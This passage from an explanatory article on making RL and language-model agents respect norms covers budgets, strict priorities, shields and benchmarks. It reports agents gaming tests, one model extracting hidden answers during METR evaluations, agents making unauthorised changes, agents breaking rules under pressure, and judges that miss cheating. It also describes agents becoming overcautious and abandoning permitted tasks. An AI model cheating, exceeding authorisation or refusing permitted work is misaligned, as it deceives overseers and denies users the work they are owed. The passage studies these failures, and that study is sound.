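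The budget contributed to these large improvements, but so did the new data and prompts. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, isolates the budget's effect better. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both less than the adaptive multiplier did. GPT-4 judged that comparison, and the models are old and small by current standards. The result is consistent with the coding example, where the right weight is hard to guess.

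When a limit applies to an average score, very safe answers can offset a very harmful one. For example, if nine responses score −1 and a tenth scores 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0. Counting each response as 0 or 1 prevents this and makes the budget a rate that people can understand.

### Budgets for newer models

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, count violations this way and combine budgets with GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the total reward, raising one multiplier also changes the influence of every other signal. They therefore normalise each signal before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does before applying its fixed weights.

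The method was tested on a model with 3 billion parameters that plans routes for a simulated car. The car had to avoid causing collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in at least 99% of scenes. The table gives results on difficult recorded scenes.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
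| No reward after any violation | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Fixed weights, tuned by hand | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Budgets | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

The budgets gave the best overall score, though the car made less progress and fell short of all three targets. It came closest on direction, which was right in 98.9% of scenes. Girgis and colleagues think the conditional reward in the second row did badly because a single violation prevents the agent from learning anything else from the scene.

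How well a budget limits violations depends on how accurately they are counted. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters to answer questions about images under two budgets of 10%, one for how often it helped with harmful requests and one for how often it refused harmless ones. A separate open model scored the responses. It ranked them fairly well but overestimated the average refusal rate by 16 percentage points.

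This bias made the second budget impossible to meet. The multiplier settles only when the *measured* rate equals the budget, so the true rate would have to equal the budget minus the bias, which here is 10% − 16% = −6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept climbing, even though the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests, and this worked against the budget for harm. Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled responses. The results below are averages over three training runs.

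| Training | Helped with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Normalising the signals separately was just as necessary. With ordinary GRPO, the multiplier on harm rose above 3, but dividing by the spread of the rewards cancelled it out, and the model helped with 10.2% of harmful requests. Separate normalisation still can't help when every response in a group edits the tests.

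Han also distorted another scorer's numbers without changing their order. Inflated scores drove both multipliers to their cap of 10 in every run, so the cap acted as a hand-set weight. Deflated scores reduced both multipliers to 0, and the model was no safer than without a budget. This is good evidence that bias in the scores can override the budget, although it comes from one small model. The 10% figure applied to training prompts that Han had chosen for difficulty, so it is little guide to the rate elsewhere, which was below 10% even without a budget.

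For the coding agent, the earlier judge catches 80% of edits and wrongly flags 10% of honest repairs. If the agent edits with probability *p*, the judge records 0.1 + 0.7*p* violations per task. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows no edits, and the designer would have to raise it to 0.17 to allow edits on one task in ten. If the judge flagged 12% of honest repairs, even an agent that never edited would exceed the budget of 0.1, and its best policy would be to give up on one task in six to stay within it.

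### The budget as an allowance

A duty not to edit the tests forbids every edit, but the budget allows one in ten, and an agent that gains from editing will use all of it. Girgis and colleagues observed this in a simple grid where an agent could step on lava in up to 1% of cases. As training went on, the multipliers adjusted and the violation rate rose towards the limit. They present this as a success because the agent used its full allowance. That behaviour is appropriate for a fuel budget, but not for a rule against lying.

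The agent also uses its allowance where it gains most. Suppose nine tasks in ten are worth 10 points and the tenth is worth 100. Editing the tests gains 4 points on an ordinary task and 40 on a valuable one. With an average budget of 0.1, the best policy is to repair honestly on every ordinary task and edit the tests on every valuable one. The agent stays within its limit but cheats on the tasks where the designer probably most wants it to be honest.

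The designer can easily remove some of this pressure by keeping a fixed penalty in addition to the multiplier, which falls to 0 once the agent is safely within its budget. With a fixed penalty of 5, the coding agent attempts an honest repair whenever a pass is worth 10, and the multiplier matters only when a pass is worth enough to make editing worthwhile again. Han's basic reward included a fixed penalty for harm.

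A penalty alone may be enough when obeying a norm loses the agent little reward. *RLVP* (2026) rewarded language-model agents for results and penalised forbidden steps, without a budget. Nearly 100% of these agents' runs were free of violations, and task success stayed high, while agents trained only on results broke the rules in almost every run. But the rules didn't affect whether the agent succeeded, so the experiment didn't test a norm like the one in the coding example, where obeying loses the agent 4 points.

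### What an average hides

Two agents can have the same expected number of violations and behave very differently. An agent that edits one test in 10% of its runs and an agent that edits 100 tests in one run out of 1,000 both average 0.1 violations per run. If deleting a customer's database also counts as one violation, an agent that does so once in 1,000 runs uses only 1% of a budget of 0.1 violations per run.

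Averages can also hide violations during training. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes *soft* violation, in which policies below the limit offset policies above it, from *hard* violation, which counts only the excess. In the multiplier example, each policy that edits exceeds the limit by 0.9, and the next nine are each 0.1 below it. Over each cycle of ten tasks, the soft violation adds up to 0, but the total hard violation grows by 0.9.

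*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a Lagrangian agent with a budget of 0.01 in simulated control tasks. The agent's best versions had hard-violation rates of 8% when balancing a pendulum and 35% when flying a quadrotor, and by the end of training the rates were 43% and 59%. A system that overrode dangerous actions had no hard violations, by design. In a third task, the final agent's runs often ended early, but this failure didn't show up in the average used to adjust the multiplier.

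### Why zero is a difficult budget

Setting a budget to 0 can turn it into a prohibition. With perfect measurement, this works for the coding agent. The multiplier rises by 1 after each edit until it is high enough to stop the agent from editing, and then stays there.

With a budget of 0, the multiplier can never fall, because violations can't be negative. If the judge is imperfect, every false alarm raises it. With the judge that catches 80% of edits and flags 10% of repairs, the agent stops editing after about eight tasks. From then on, each repair adds 0.1 to the multiplier on average. After roughly 550 tasks the multiplier passes 60, the weight above which this judge's false alarms make the agent give up on every task. Giving up doesn't lower the multiplier, so the agent never tries again.

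Real violations at a low rate have a similar effect. A policy that still edits in 1% of its tasks adds 10 to the multiplier every 1,000 tasks. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that the usual guarantees depend on a *Slater-type* condition, which typically requires some policy to stay strictly below the limit. No policy can have fewer than 0 violations, so the guarantees don't cover a limit of 0. Capping the multiplier stops it from growing indefinitely, but if it always ends up at the cap, the designer is choosing a fixed weight again.

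### Stricter kinds of limit

Defenders of budgets can answer many of these objections by limiting something other than the average. The most direct way is to limit the violations in each run. The designer adds the number of violations so far to the state and removes any action that would exceed the limit. A limit of one edit per run rules out the agent that edits 100 tests at once. But violations come in whole numbers, so the only stricter limit is zero, which is a prohibition.

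A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad run. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) explains that an expected limit doesn't directly express compliance on individual requests, and lists chance constraints among the alternatives. Their effect depends on how a bad run is defined. Limiting the chance of *any* edit to 5% rules out the agent that edits one test in 10% of its runs, but allows the one that edits 100 tests in 0.1% of them. Limiting the chance of *more than ten* edits to 0.05% allows the first agent and rules out the second. Once a run counts as bad, further violations in it make no difference unless a separate penalty applies to each one.

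*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost. HC-RLHF replaces that limit with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so a low average can't by itself make up for rare but very high costs. Neither method rules out violations, so an agent that gains from them can still commit some within the limits.

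The designer can also set a separate budget for each level of severity. The coding agent could have a budget of 1 in 100 for editing tests and 1 in 100,000 for deleting customer data, each with its own multiplier. Editing tests less often then wouldn't allow it to delete data more often. This is sensible for minor violations that are partly accidental, and the designer can check each limit against a separate count.

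A budget works much less well for grave violations. The multiplier responds only to violations that have already happened, so if it starts at 0, several deletions must occur before it is high enough to discourage more. That may be acceptable in a simulator. The budget is also far smaller than the judge's likely error. If the judge wrongly reports a deletion once in 1,000 tasks, an agent that has never deleted anything appears to do so at 100 times the permitted rate, and the multiplier climbs as it does with a budget of 0. For an act that should almost never happen, the designer needs either a much more accurate check or a way to prevent the act entirely.

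## Giving rules strict priority or blocking actions

A budget lets the agent break a norm as long as it doesn't do so too often. If no outcome should justify a violation, the designer can rank the violation signal above the outcome signal, so that outcomes matter only when choosing between options with equal violations, or remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses.

Both approaches are simple when every action has a certain result, but some actions carry only a risk of a violation. Suppose the coding agent can run an unreviewed repair script from the internet. The script is likely to make the test suite pass, but it has a 1-in-100 chance of overwriting a test file, which counts as one violation.

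| Option | Expected outcome | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 6 | 0 |
| Unreviewed script | 9 | 0.01 |
| Editing the tests | 10 | 1 |
| Stopping and reporting | 0 | 0 |

### Violations first, outcomes second

A *lexicographic* order works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Here the agent compares expected violations first. Honest repair and stopping tie at 0, so the agent then compares outcomes and chooses honest repair. It would make the same choice even if a pass were worth 1,000 points.

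Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári studied rankings of this kind in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), and Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed further algorithms for them in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In a simple version, the agent repeats four steps:

1. For each available action, estimate the total violations and the total outcome reward that will follow.
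2. Discard every action that doesn't have the lowest expected violations.
3. Take the remaining action with the highest expected outcome, apart from occasional random choices to explore.
4. Observe the result and update both estimates, on the assumption that later choices will follow the same rule.

The second step needs a tolerance because learned estimates are almost never exactly equal. Suppose the agent estimates 0.003 violations for honest repair and 0.001 for stopping, when the true number is 0 for both. Without a tolerance, the agent discards honest repair and gives up on the task because of a meaningless difference of 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.005, it keeps both options and chooses honest repair. With a tolerance of 0.01 or more, it would also keep the script as an option.

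The tolerance applies at every step, so small risks can add up. Over 40 steps, a tolerance of 0.005 could allow up to 0.2 extra violations. A tolerance can also make preferences circular. Suppose three repair methods have outcomes of 6, 7 and 8 and expected violations of 0, 0.004 and 0.008. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, because each has a better outcome and the extra violations are within the tolerance. But the first beats the third, because the difference of 0.008 exceeds the tolerance. Gábor and colleagues avoided such circles with fixed thresholds, which treat all values on the acceptable side as equal. A threshold of 0.005 would work much like a budget here, ranking the second method best, followed by the first and then the third.

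A learning agent also has to discover the risks. If it runs the script 100 times in training, there is a 37% chance that it never sees a violation. It then estimates the risk at 0 and prefers the script, despite the strict ranking. False alarms can instead make the agent too cautious. The earlier judge flags 10% of honest repairs, so repair appears to have 0.1 violations and stopping 0, and the agent always stops. With a weighted sum, the agent would still choose repair if the weight was below 60, but a strict ranking would need a tolerance of at least 0.1 violations.

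A lexicographic agent, which ranks avoiding violations first, minimises their total number. It will therefore edit one test now to avoid editing two at the next step, even though a prohibition on editing tests would rule out the first edit.

### Ranking several values

A designer may want to rank more than two signals. Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli developed "rulebooks" to help robots rank competing goals, according to Iowa State University. Engineers often instead combine goals such as safety, legality and passenger comfort into one weighted score.

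*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) uses weights to make an agent behave as a ranking of values requires. It extends the earlier method of ethical embedding to several ranked values, including "achievement", the agent's success at its own task. An earlier workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023), gives an algorithm for this and proves that suitable weights exist in any finite environment.

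For two signals, the weight must again exceed every weight at which another policy ties with the best policy under the ranking. Editing the tests ties with honest repair at a weight of 4, but the script ties with honest repair at 3/0.01 = 300, so the weight must now be above 300. For more than two values, the proof merges the lower-ranked ones into a single weighted reward and then finds a weight for the next value up.

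The algorithm again starts from the convex hull, but uses linear programming to find small weights that make the top-ranked policy optimal.

The workshop paper tested this on a simulated car whose priorities were, in order, to avoid pedestrians, avoid bumpy areas and reach its destination. The car received 14 for reaching its destination and −1 for each step that didn't reach it. Each collision scored −10 for safety, and each bump scored −10 for comfort.

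| Policy | Achievement | Comfort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for achievement alone | 10 | −20 | −7.5 |
| Best under the ranking | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a basic learning agent trained with them learned the second policy. But safety has the highest rank and the lowest weight. A collision subtracts 5.5 points from the car's reward and a bump subtracts 7.5. On a different road, where the car could avoid a bump only by hitting a pedestrian, the same reward would favour hitting the pedestrian. The weights are correct for the road on which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed them, but they don't preserve the ranking elsewhere.

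Computing the weights also takes much longer as the number of values grows. In a synthetic grid with one dimension per value and seven positions along each, the calculation took about 6 seconds for four values, 12 minutes for six and 4.8 hours for seven. Computing the convex hull took nearly all of this time. If people later change the ranking, the designer can reuse the hull and recompute the weights in a fraction of a second.

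### Removing actions before the agent chooses

A *shield* removes forbidden actions from the agent's options instead of ranking or scoring them, and the agent chooses from the rest. For the coding agent, the simplest shield is a file permission that makes the tests read-only. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed a more general method that builds shields from rules written in temporal logic.

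A shield that checks only the current action can allow one that makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the agent can start a background job that will overwrite the tests in an hour and that nobody can cancel. Starting the job doesn't itself change any tests, so the shield allows it.

To prevent this, the designer can compute a set of safe states in advance. The designer starts with all the states in which no violation has occurred and deletes any state where every action could lead out of the set. Deleting one state may make others unsafe, so the designer repeats this until the set stops changing. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent in the set. In this case, the designer deletes the state with the job running, so the shield blocks the command that starts the job. It also blocks the unreviewed script, which could lead to an overwritten test.

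This calculation requires a list of every state that each action could lead to, but not their probabilities. A designer who accepts small risks can instead block only actions whose chance of a violation is above a limit, but this requires the probabilities too. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect whether the norm is violated. A model for protecting the test files, for example, has to cover which commands can change them but not how the repaired program works.

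A shield that sometimes misses forbidden actions also gives the agent a reason to keep trying. Suppose it blocks each attempt to edit the tests with probability 0.8, and blocked attempts have no penalty. If the results are independent, five different attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success. Trying to cheat five times therefore has an expected reward of 6.7, more than the 6 for honest repair. The designer can remove this incentive by penalising blocked attempts or ending the task after the first one. As Neufeld's Pac-Man results suggested, training the agent with penalties for forbidden actions also helps, so that it doesn't learn a strategy that depends on those actions.

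### The best policy that satisfies a formula

The logical formulas that Makarova and Abbas use in place of an act signal can also express a limit on risk. For the coding agent, a formula could require that, with probability at least 0.99, the agent overwrites no test before it hands over its work. The script only just satisfies this formula and has the best outcome of the options that do. If the required probability were 0.995, the agent would have to choose honest repair.

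The algorithm starts with any policy that satisfies the formula and then improves it one state at a time:

1. For each action in the state, calculate the probability of satisfying the formula if the agent takes that action and then follows its current policy.
2. Discard actions for which this probability is too low.
3. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if it improves on the current one.
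4. Move to the next state, and stop when no change helps.

The calculation needs the transition probabilities for every state and action. Unlike ordinary policy improvement, it may also miss the best policy. Suppose a norm requires reviewing a script's output before submitting it. The agent currently repairs the code by hand, but if it ran a script, its policy would submit the output without review. Running the script and then reviewing the output would be best, but the algorithm can't find this policy because only changing both choices at once would help. At the first state, it rejects the script because the current policy would skip the review. At the later state, it doesn't add the review because reviewing takes time and lowers the reward.

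Makarova and Abbas's algorithm can escape such traps by making some choices at random. In one test, on a robot navigation problem with six states, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at its best setting. Both test problems were small enough to check every policy by brute force, so the experiments don't show that the algorithm would work on a larger problem.

The proof that every policy along the way satisfies the formula also appears to have a gap. The formula applies to the whole run, but the algorithm checks the probability from the state it is changing. Suppose the agent could run one risky script early in the task and another later, each with a 1% chance of a violation. The algorithm can add the first script while the rest of the run is safe, then add the second because the probability from that point on is still 0.99. But the probability for the whole run is then 0.99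 × 0.99, or about 0.98, which is below the limit. Checking the probability from the start of the run after every change would fix this.

The methods differ most in how much the designer has to know beforehand.

| Method | What it requires | Treatment of the script |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic learning | Both signals, and training runs that reveal violations | Rejected if its estimated risk is above the tolerance |
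| Weights computed from a ranking | All states, rewards and transition probabilities | Rejected, with a weight above 300 |
| Shield that looks ahead | Forbidden states, and every state that each action could lead to | Blocked |
| Policy improvement under a formula | All rewards and transition probabilities, and the states to which each term of the formula applies | Allowed if the required probability is 0.99 or lower |

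### Duties under risk

Under strict priority, the agent rejects the script because of a 1% risk, and would do the same for a risk of one in a billion. A weighted sum is less extreme. With a penalty of *w* per violation, the script scores 9 − 0.01*w*, so honest repair is better only if *w* is above 300. If the risk is *r*, the penalty has to be above 3/*r*, which is 3 million for a risk of one in a million.

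Most people would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of overwriting a file. Strict priority is even less plausible when every useful action has some risk. Repairing the project by hand could also damage a test if the agent mistypes a command. If stopping has no risk, an agent that gives violations strict priority will always stop.

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise a problem for theories on which some acts are wrong however good the consequences. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be causing the avalanche on purpose. A theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent needs a threshold for how likely it must be that the skier is innocent before shooting is wrong.

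Jackson and Smith point out a problem with the obvious answer, which is to forbid an act only if its risk of a violation is above a threshold. Two acts can each fall below the threshold while the risk from doing both is above it. The theory would then permit shooting each of two skiers but forbid shooting both. With a threshold of 1.5%, the coding agent could likewise run either of two scripts that each have a 1% risk, but not both, because the combined risk is almost 2%.

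One reply is to apply the threshold to each act separately and accept the total risk. This has some appeal if each act puts a different person at risk, since nobody then faces a risk above the threshold. But it works badly for an agent that acts thousands of times. After 100 such scripts, the chance of at least one violation is 63%, and an agent could take any large risk by splitting it into steps that each fall below the threshold.

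The alternative is to apply the threshold to the whole task. Running the first script may then make the second one impermissible, even though either would have been permissible alone. This seems acceptable for a trained agent, because the designer is choosing a policy for the whole task rather than judging each act separately. The state has to record how much risk the agent has already taken, and the limit becomes a chance constraint like those in the discussion of budgets.

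Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach defend absolute priorities differently in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), using ordinary expected utility theory. One way to fit absolute priorities into that theory is to cap the total value of the less important goods. Suppose the outcomes of a task can be worth at most 400 points in total, and a violation has a penalty of 500. No outcome can then justify a violation that is certain to happen, but a 1% risk of one has an expected penalty of only 5 points. On an ordinary task, the script gains 3 points over honest repair, which is less than the expected penalty, so the agent rejects it. If a pass is worth 100 points instead of 10, the script gains 30 and the agent runs it.

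This seems the most sensible reply where the limit is realistic. It keeps the agent from cheating deliberately without stopping it from acting because of tiny risks. But the penalty is now an ordinary finite weight, and the designer has to be confident about the largest outcome that could be at stake.

The designer can also write a norm about the risky act itself. If a rule forbids running unreviewed scripts, running one is always a violation, whether or not it damages a test. Running a reviewed script breaks no rule, even if a small risk remains. Many ordinary safety rules, such as speed limits, work like this, and drivers can break a speed limit without hurting anyone. The designer must still judge which risks are serious enough to need a rule, but the agent can then follow a strict ranking without treating every remote possibility of harm as a violation.

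### When the ranking should change

Knoks and Slavkovik object that a fixed ranking gives each value the same relative importance in every situation. In their example, rescuing a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise. But keeping a promise can matter more than sparing someone a minor inconvenience. An agent that always ranks welfare above promises would break any promise to spare someone the slightest discomfort.

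The designer can handle this example with a more detailed ranking that puts serious harm first, promises second and minor harm third. A promise then outweighs minor harm but not serious harm. Exceptions can handle some other cases, such as a promise obtained by deception. But many minor harms together still can't outweigh a promise under this ranking. Each further distinction also adds a value, and the calculation already took almost five hours with seven values in the synthetic grid.

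Knoks and Slavkovik also object to treating the agent's success as a moral value. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues don't allow achievement to rank first, but it can rank above some other values, so the agent may sometimes put its task ahead of morality. This is a fair criticism of the label "ethical", but always ranking achievement last would also cause problems. If the coding agent has a norm against long file names and ranks it above finishing the task, even a tiny risk of creating one will make it stop. It makes sense to rank minor norms below the task or give a finite penalty for breaking them.

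### Learning priorities from feedback

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that learns its priorities from corrections. It uses rules of the form "if this fact holds, do this kind of action", where the fact is the agent's reason for the action. Some rules have priority over others, but the designer doesn't have to rank them all in advance or assign numbers to them.

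Suppose the coding agent has one rule to contact nobody outside the company if the user has asked for confidentiality, and another to warn customers if their data is exposed. In a case where both facts hold, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the rules that apply and checks whether any action satisfies all of them. Here none does.
2. It follows the rule with higher priority. If neither has priority, it picks one at random.
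3. A shield removes every action that doesn't fit the chosen rule, and the agent picks from the rest.
4. If the choice was wrong, a "moral judge" tells the agent what it should have done and why.
5. The agent adds that rule if it doesn't have it yet, and gives it priority over the rules it followed.

If the agent stays silent, the judge might respond that it should have warned the customers because their data was exposed. The agent will then give warnings priority over confidentiality. People can easily give this kind of correction, and it gives the agent a specific reason to cite for its next decision.

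The method only partly resolves the objection about context. Baum and colleagues use what the philosopher John Horty calls a *fixed priority* theory, so once the agent has ranked two rules, their order stays the same in every situation. Suppose the exposed data was already public, and this time the judge wants the agent to stay silent. If the judge gives confidentiality as the reason, the agent has to rank each rule above the other, which is impossible. If the judge instead says that the data was already public, the agent can learn a new rule with priority over warnings. The priorities can adapt to context, but only if the state includes the relevant fact and the judge cites it. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, although a judge could give conflicting corrections like these without being inconsistent.

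The fifth step can also give the new rule priority over too many others. If the agent was following the rule against editing tests when it stayed silent, the correction gives warnings priority over that rule too, although the two didn't conflict. The agent might then edit a test to send a warning. It would be safer to give the new rule priority only over rules that prevented the right action.

The shield also needs a list of the immediate actions that can begin each required course of action. Baum and colleagues assume that the designer supplies this list for every state. That is manageable in their example, a grid where a delivery robot has to rescue drowning people and avoid pushing others off a bridge. For a coding agent, the designer would have to identify every command that could be the first step in warning a customer.

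The 2024 paper contains no experiments. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first prototype and tested it in versions of the bridge world. A shield can enforce the duty not to push anyone off the bridge, but the duty to rescue people requires a sequence of moves, so a separate network can learn how to fulfil it. Dargasz reports that the agent learned its reasons from feedback and acted on them, and that a comparison with ethical embedding supported the approach. The experiments also revealed limitations in both the design and the prototype.

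This is evidence that the parts can work together, but not that the agent can learn when priorities should change. The feedback came from a program that followed predefined rules, so the experiment didn't test how the agent handles people who disagree or give incomplete reasons. The basic bridge problem has only two duties, and the agent only has to learn which comes first. A more informative test would use feedback from people and include situations in which the same two duties should rank differently.

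## Testing what the agent has learned

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its measure, the *50% time horizon*, is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

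| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The first number may also underestimate the model's honest ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

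The same problem arises with the coding agent. Suppose it attempts 100 tasks, repairs the code honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30, and passes by editing the tests in the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if the attempts with edited tests count as failures, 57% if the designer leaves them out, and 70% if they count as successes. None of these figures shows how often the agent broke the norm.

A designer can test a trained agent in five steps:

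1. Report outcomes and violations separately.
2. Raise the stakes.
3. Change the wording and setting of the norm, but not the norm itself.
4. Give the agent opportunities for new acts of the forbidden kind.
5. Run the tests without the judge that supplied the penalties in training.

### Reporting outcomes and violations separately

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, did this on a large scale. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the agent chooses from a list of actions. The agent earns points for reaching goals, and labels on the actions record 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, stealing and killing. *AI Deception* (2023) summarises the original finding that agents trained on the game reward without ethical safeguards were the best at reaching their goals, but also behaved unethically most often.

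In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran new experiments on ten of the games. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and violations relative to those of an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with penalties from a judge | 27.7 | 106 |
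| Trained on points, with a judge given half the weight in each choice | 15.6 | 100 |
| Judge alone chooses | 11.9 | 95 |

Training with penalties reduced violations by about a third and lost only 7% of the points, so the trade-off was much less steep than the first two rows suggest. The last agent had the fewest violations but scored no better than random play. Its low count therefore says little about how an agent would behave while competently pursuing a goal. (The last two rows average over several agents, each of which used a judge for one kind of violation or harm.)

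Recent benchmarks apply the same separation to office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change the agent made with a list of changes the user had authorised. If the user asked for a reply to a customer, for example, adding a comment to a linked internal ticket was a violation. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6% of runs), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

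Across all the models, 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. This figure includes ambiguous requests, for which the program treated the goal as automatically met and any change as a violation. Without those requests, the figure was 4.1%.

More capable models don't consistently behave better or worse. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that stronger coding models generally cheated more. But *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on security tasks in runs with no restrictions, and stayed within its authorised scope 35.6 points more often in separate runs with a stated scope. A designer can also measure capability and compliance in separate runs, to avoid mistaking an agent that is too weak to reach a forbidden shortcut for an honest one.

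### How judge errors change the result

*ImpossibleBench* also shows how many violations a judge can miss. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the agents to follow the instructions. Any agent that passed must have cheated, so the researchers could check judges against known cases. Language-model judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on realistic projects with many files. In one case, a judge accepted an agent's excuse that it was preserving "backward compatibility".

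Suppose the judge for the coding agent catches half of all edits and wrongly flags 10% of honest repairs. With a penalty weight of *w*, honest repair is worth 6 − 0.1*w*, editing is worth 10 − 0.5*w*, and stopping is worth 0.

| Weight | Honest repair | Editing the tests | Stopping | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Editing |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Editing and repair tie |
| 30 | 3 | −5 | 0 | Repair |
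| 60 | 0 | −20 | 0 | Repair and stopping tie |
| 80 | −2 | −30 | 0 | Stopping |

Repair beats editing only when *w* is above 10, compared with 4 for a perfect judge. Stopping beats repair when *w* is above 60, as with the earlier judge, because the false-alarm rate is the same. A designer who responds to missed violations by raising the weight can therefore end up with an agent that stops instead of making the repair.

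This excessive caution appears first on hard tasks. If honest repair succeeds with probability *q*, it beats editing when *w* is above 25(1 − *q*) and beats stopping when *w* is below 100*q*. When *w* is 30, the agent gives up on any task where *q* is below 0.3. If *q* is below 0.2, no value of *w* makes honest repair the best option. The designer can check whether the agent abandons hard but permitted tasks much more often than easy ones, and then have people review the honest repairs that the judge flagged.

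The same errors distort the test results. If the agent edits with probability *p* and otherwise attempts a repair, the judge flags 0.1 + 0.4*p* of its runs. A flag rate of 14% then means that the agent edits in 10% of runs. But if the judge flags 12% of honest repairs rather than 10%, the same flag rate means that the agent edits in only about 5%. The designer needs enough hand-labelled runs to estimate both error rates, or a direct check such as comparing the test files before and after the run.

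### Raising the stakes

An agent that avoids violations when little is at stake may have learned a prohibition or only a finite penalty. To distinguish them, the designer can increase the value of success or make it harder to succeed without a violation. If violations then become more frequent, the agent has learned to trade the norm off against success. If they stay at zero, it behaves as if the norm were a prohibition, at least over the range tested.

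If the agent can observe how much success is worth, the designer can estimate the penalty behind this trade-off. Suppose the coding agent starts editing when a pass is worth more than 50. At that value, editing gains it 0.4 × 50 = 20 points over honest repair, so it behaves as if each edit had a penalty of 20. With the same penalty and a pass worth 40, it should edit only when honest repair succeeds less than half the time. If it behaves differently, a single fixed penalty doesn't explain its behaviour.

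Language-model agents usually don't see a numerical reward during testing, so researchers raise the pressure in the instructions. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) compares agents under low and high pressure and measures their usefulness separately from their rule-following. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent could complete the task only by breaking a rule. In the high-pressure version, the instructions told the agent to see the task through, and software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

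| Where the rule appeared | Violations without added pressure | Violations with added pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the agent had opened the relevant section before it first used a work tool, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain these results. In half of the task pairs where an agent broke the rule only under pressure, it did so before the first reminder, so the initial instruction to finish was enough to prompt the violation in those cases.

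In these scenarios, the agent cannot fully succeed by honest means. ScopeBench has the same design, and Caldwell and colleagues say that its violation rates are an upper bound on the rates to expect when an agent also has a permitted way to succeed. A designer should therefore test the agent both on tasks it can complete honestly and on tasks it can't. If the coding agent edits the tests only when it can't repair the code, it may need training on when to stop and report. If it also edits them when it could repair the code, it prefers the shortcut.

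### Changing the wording and the setting

An agent that has learned a norm should follow it however the designer phrases it. Caldwell and colleagues gave agents the same restrictions in a short, casual message and in a formal document, and found no significant difference in violations. This is encouraging, but both versions were part of the agent's instructions. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, all 12 models broke a rule more often when it was in an internal document than when the user stated it, so those agents seem to give more weight to rules that come from the user.

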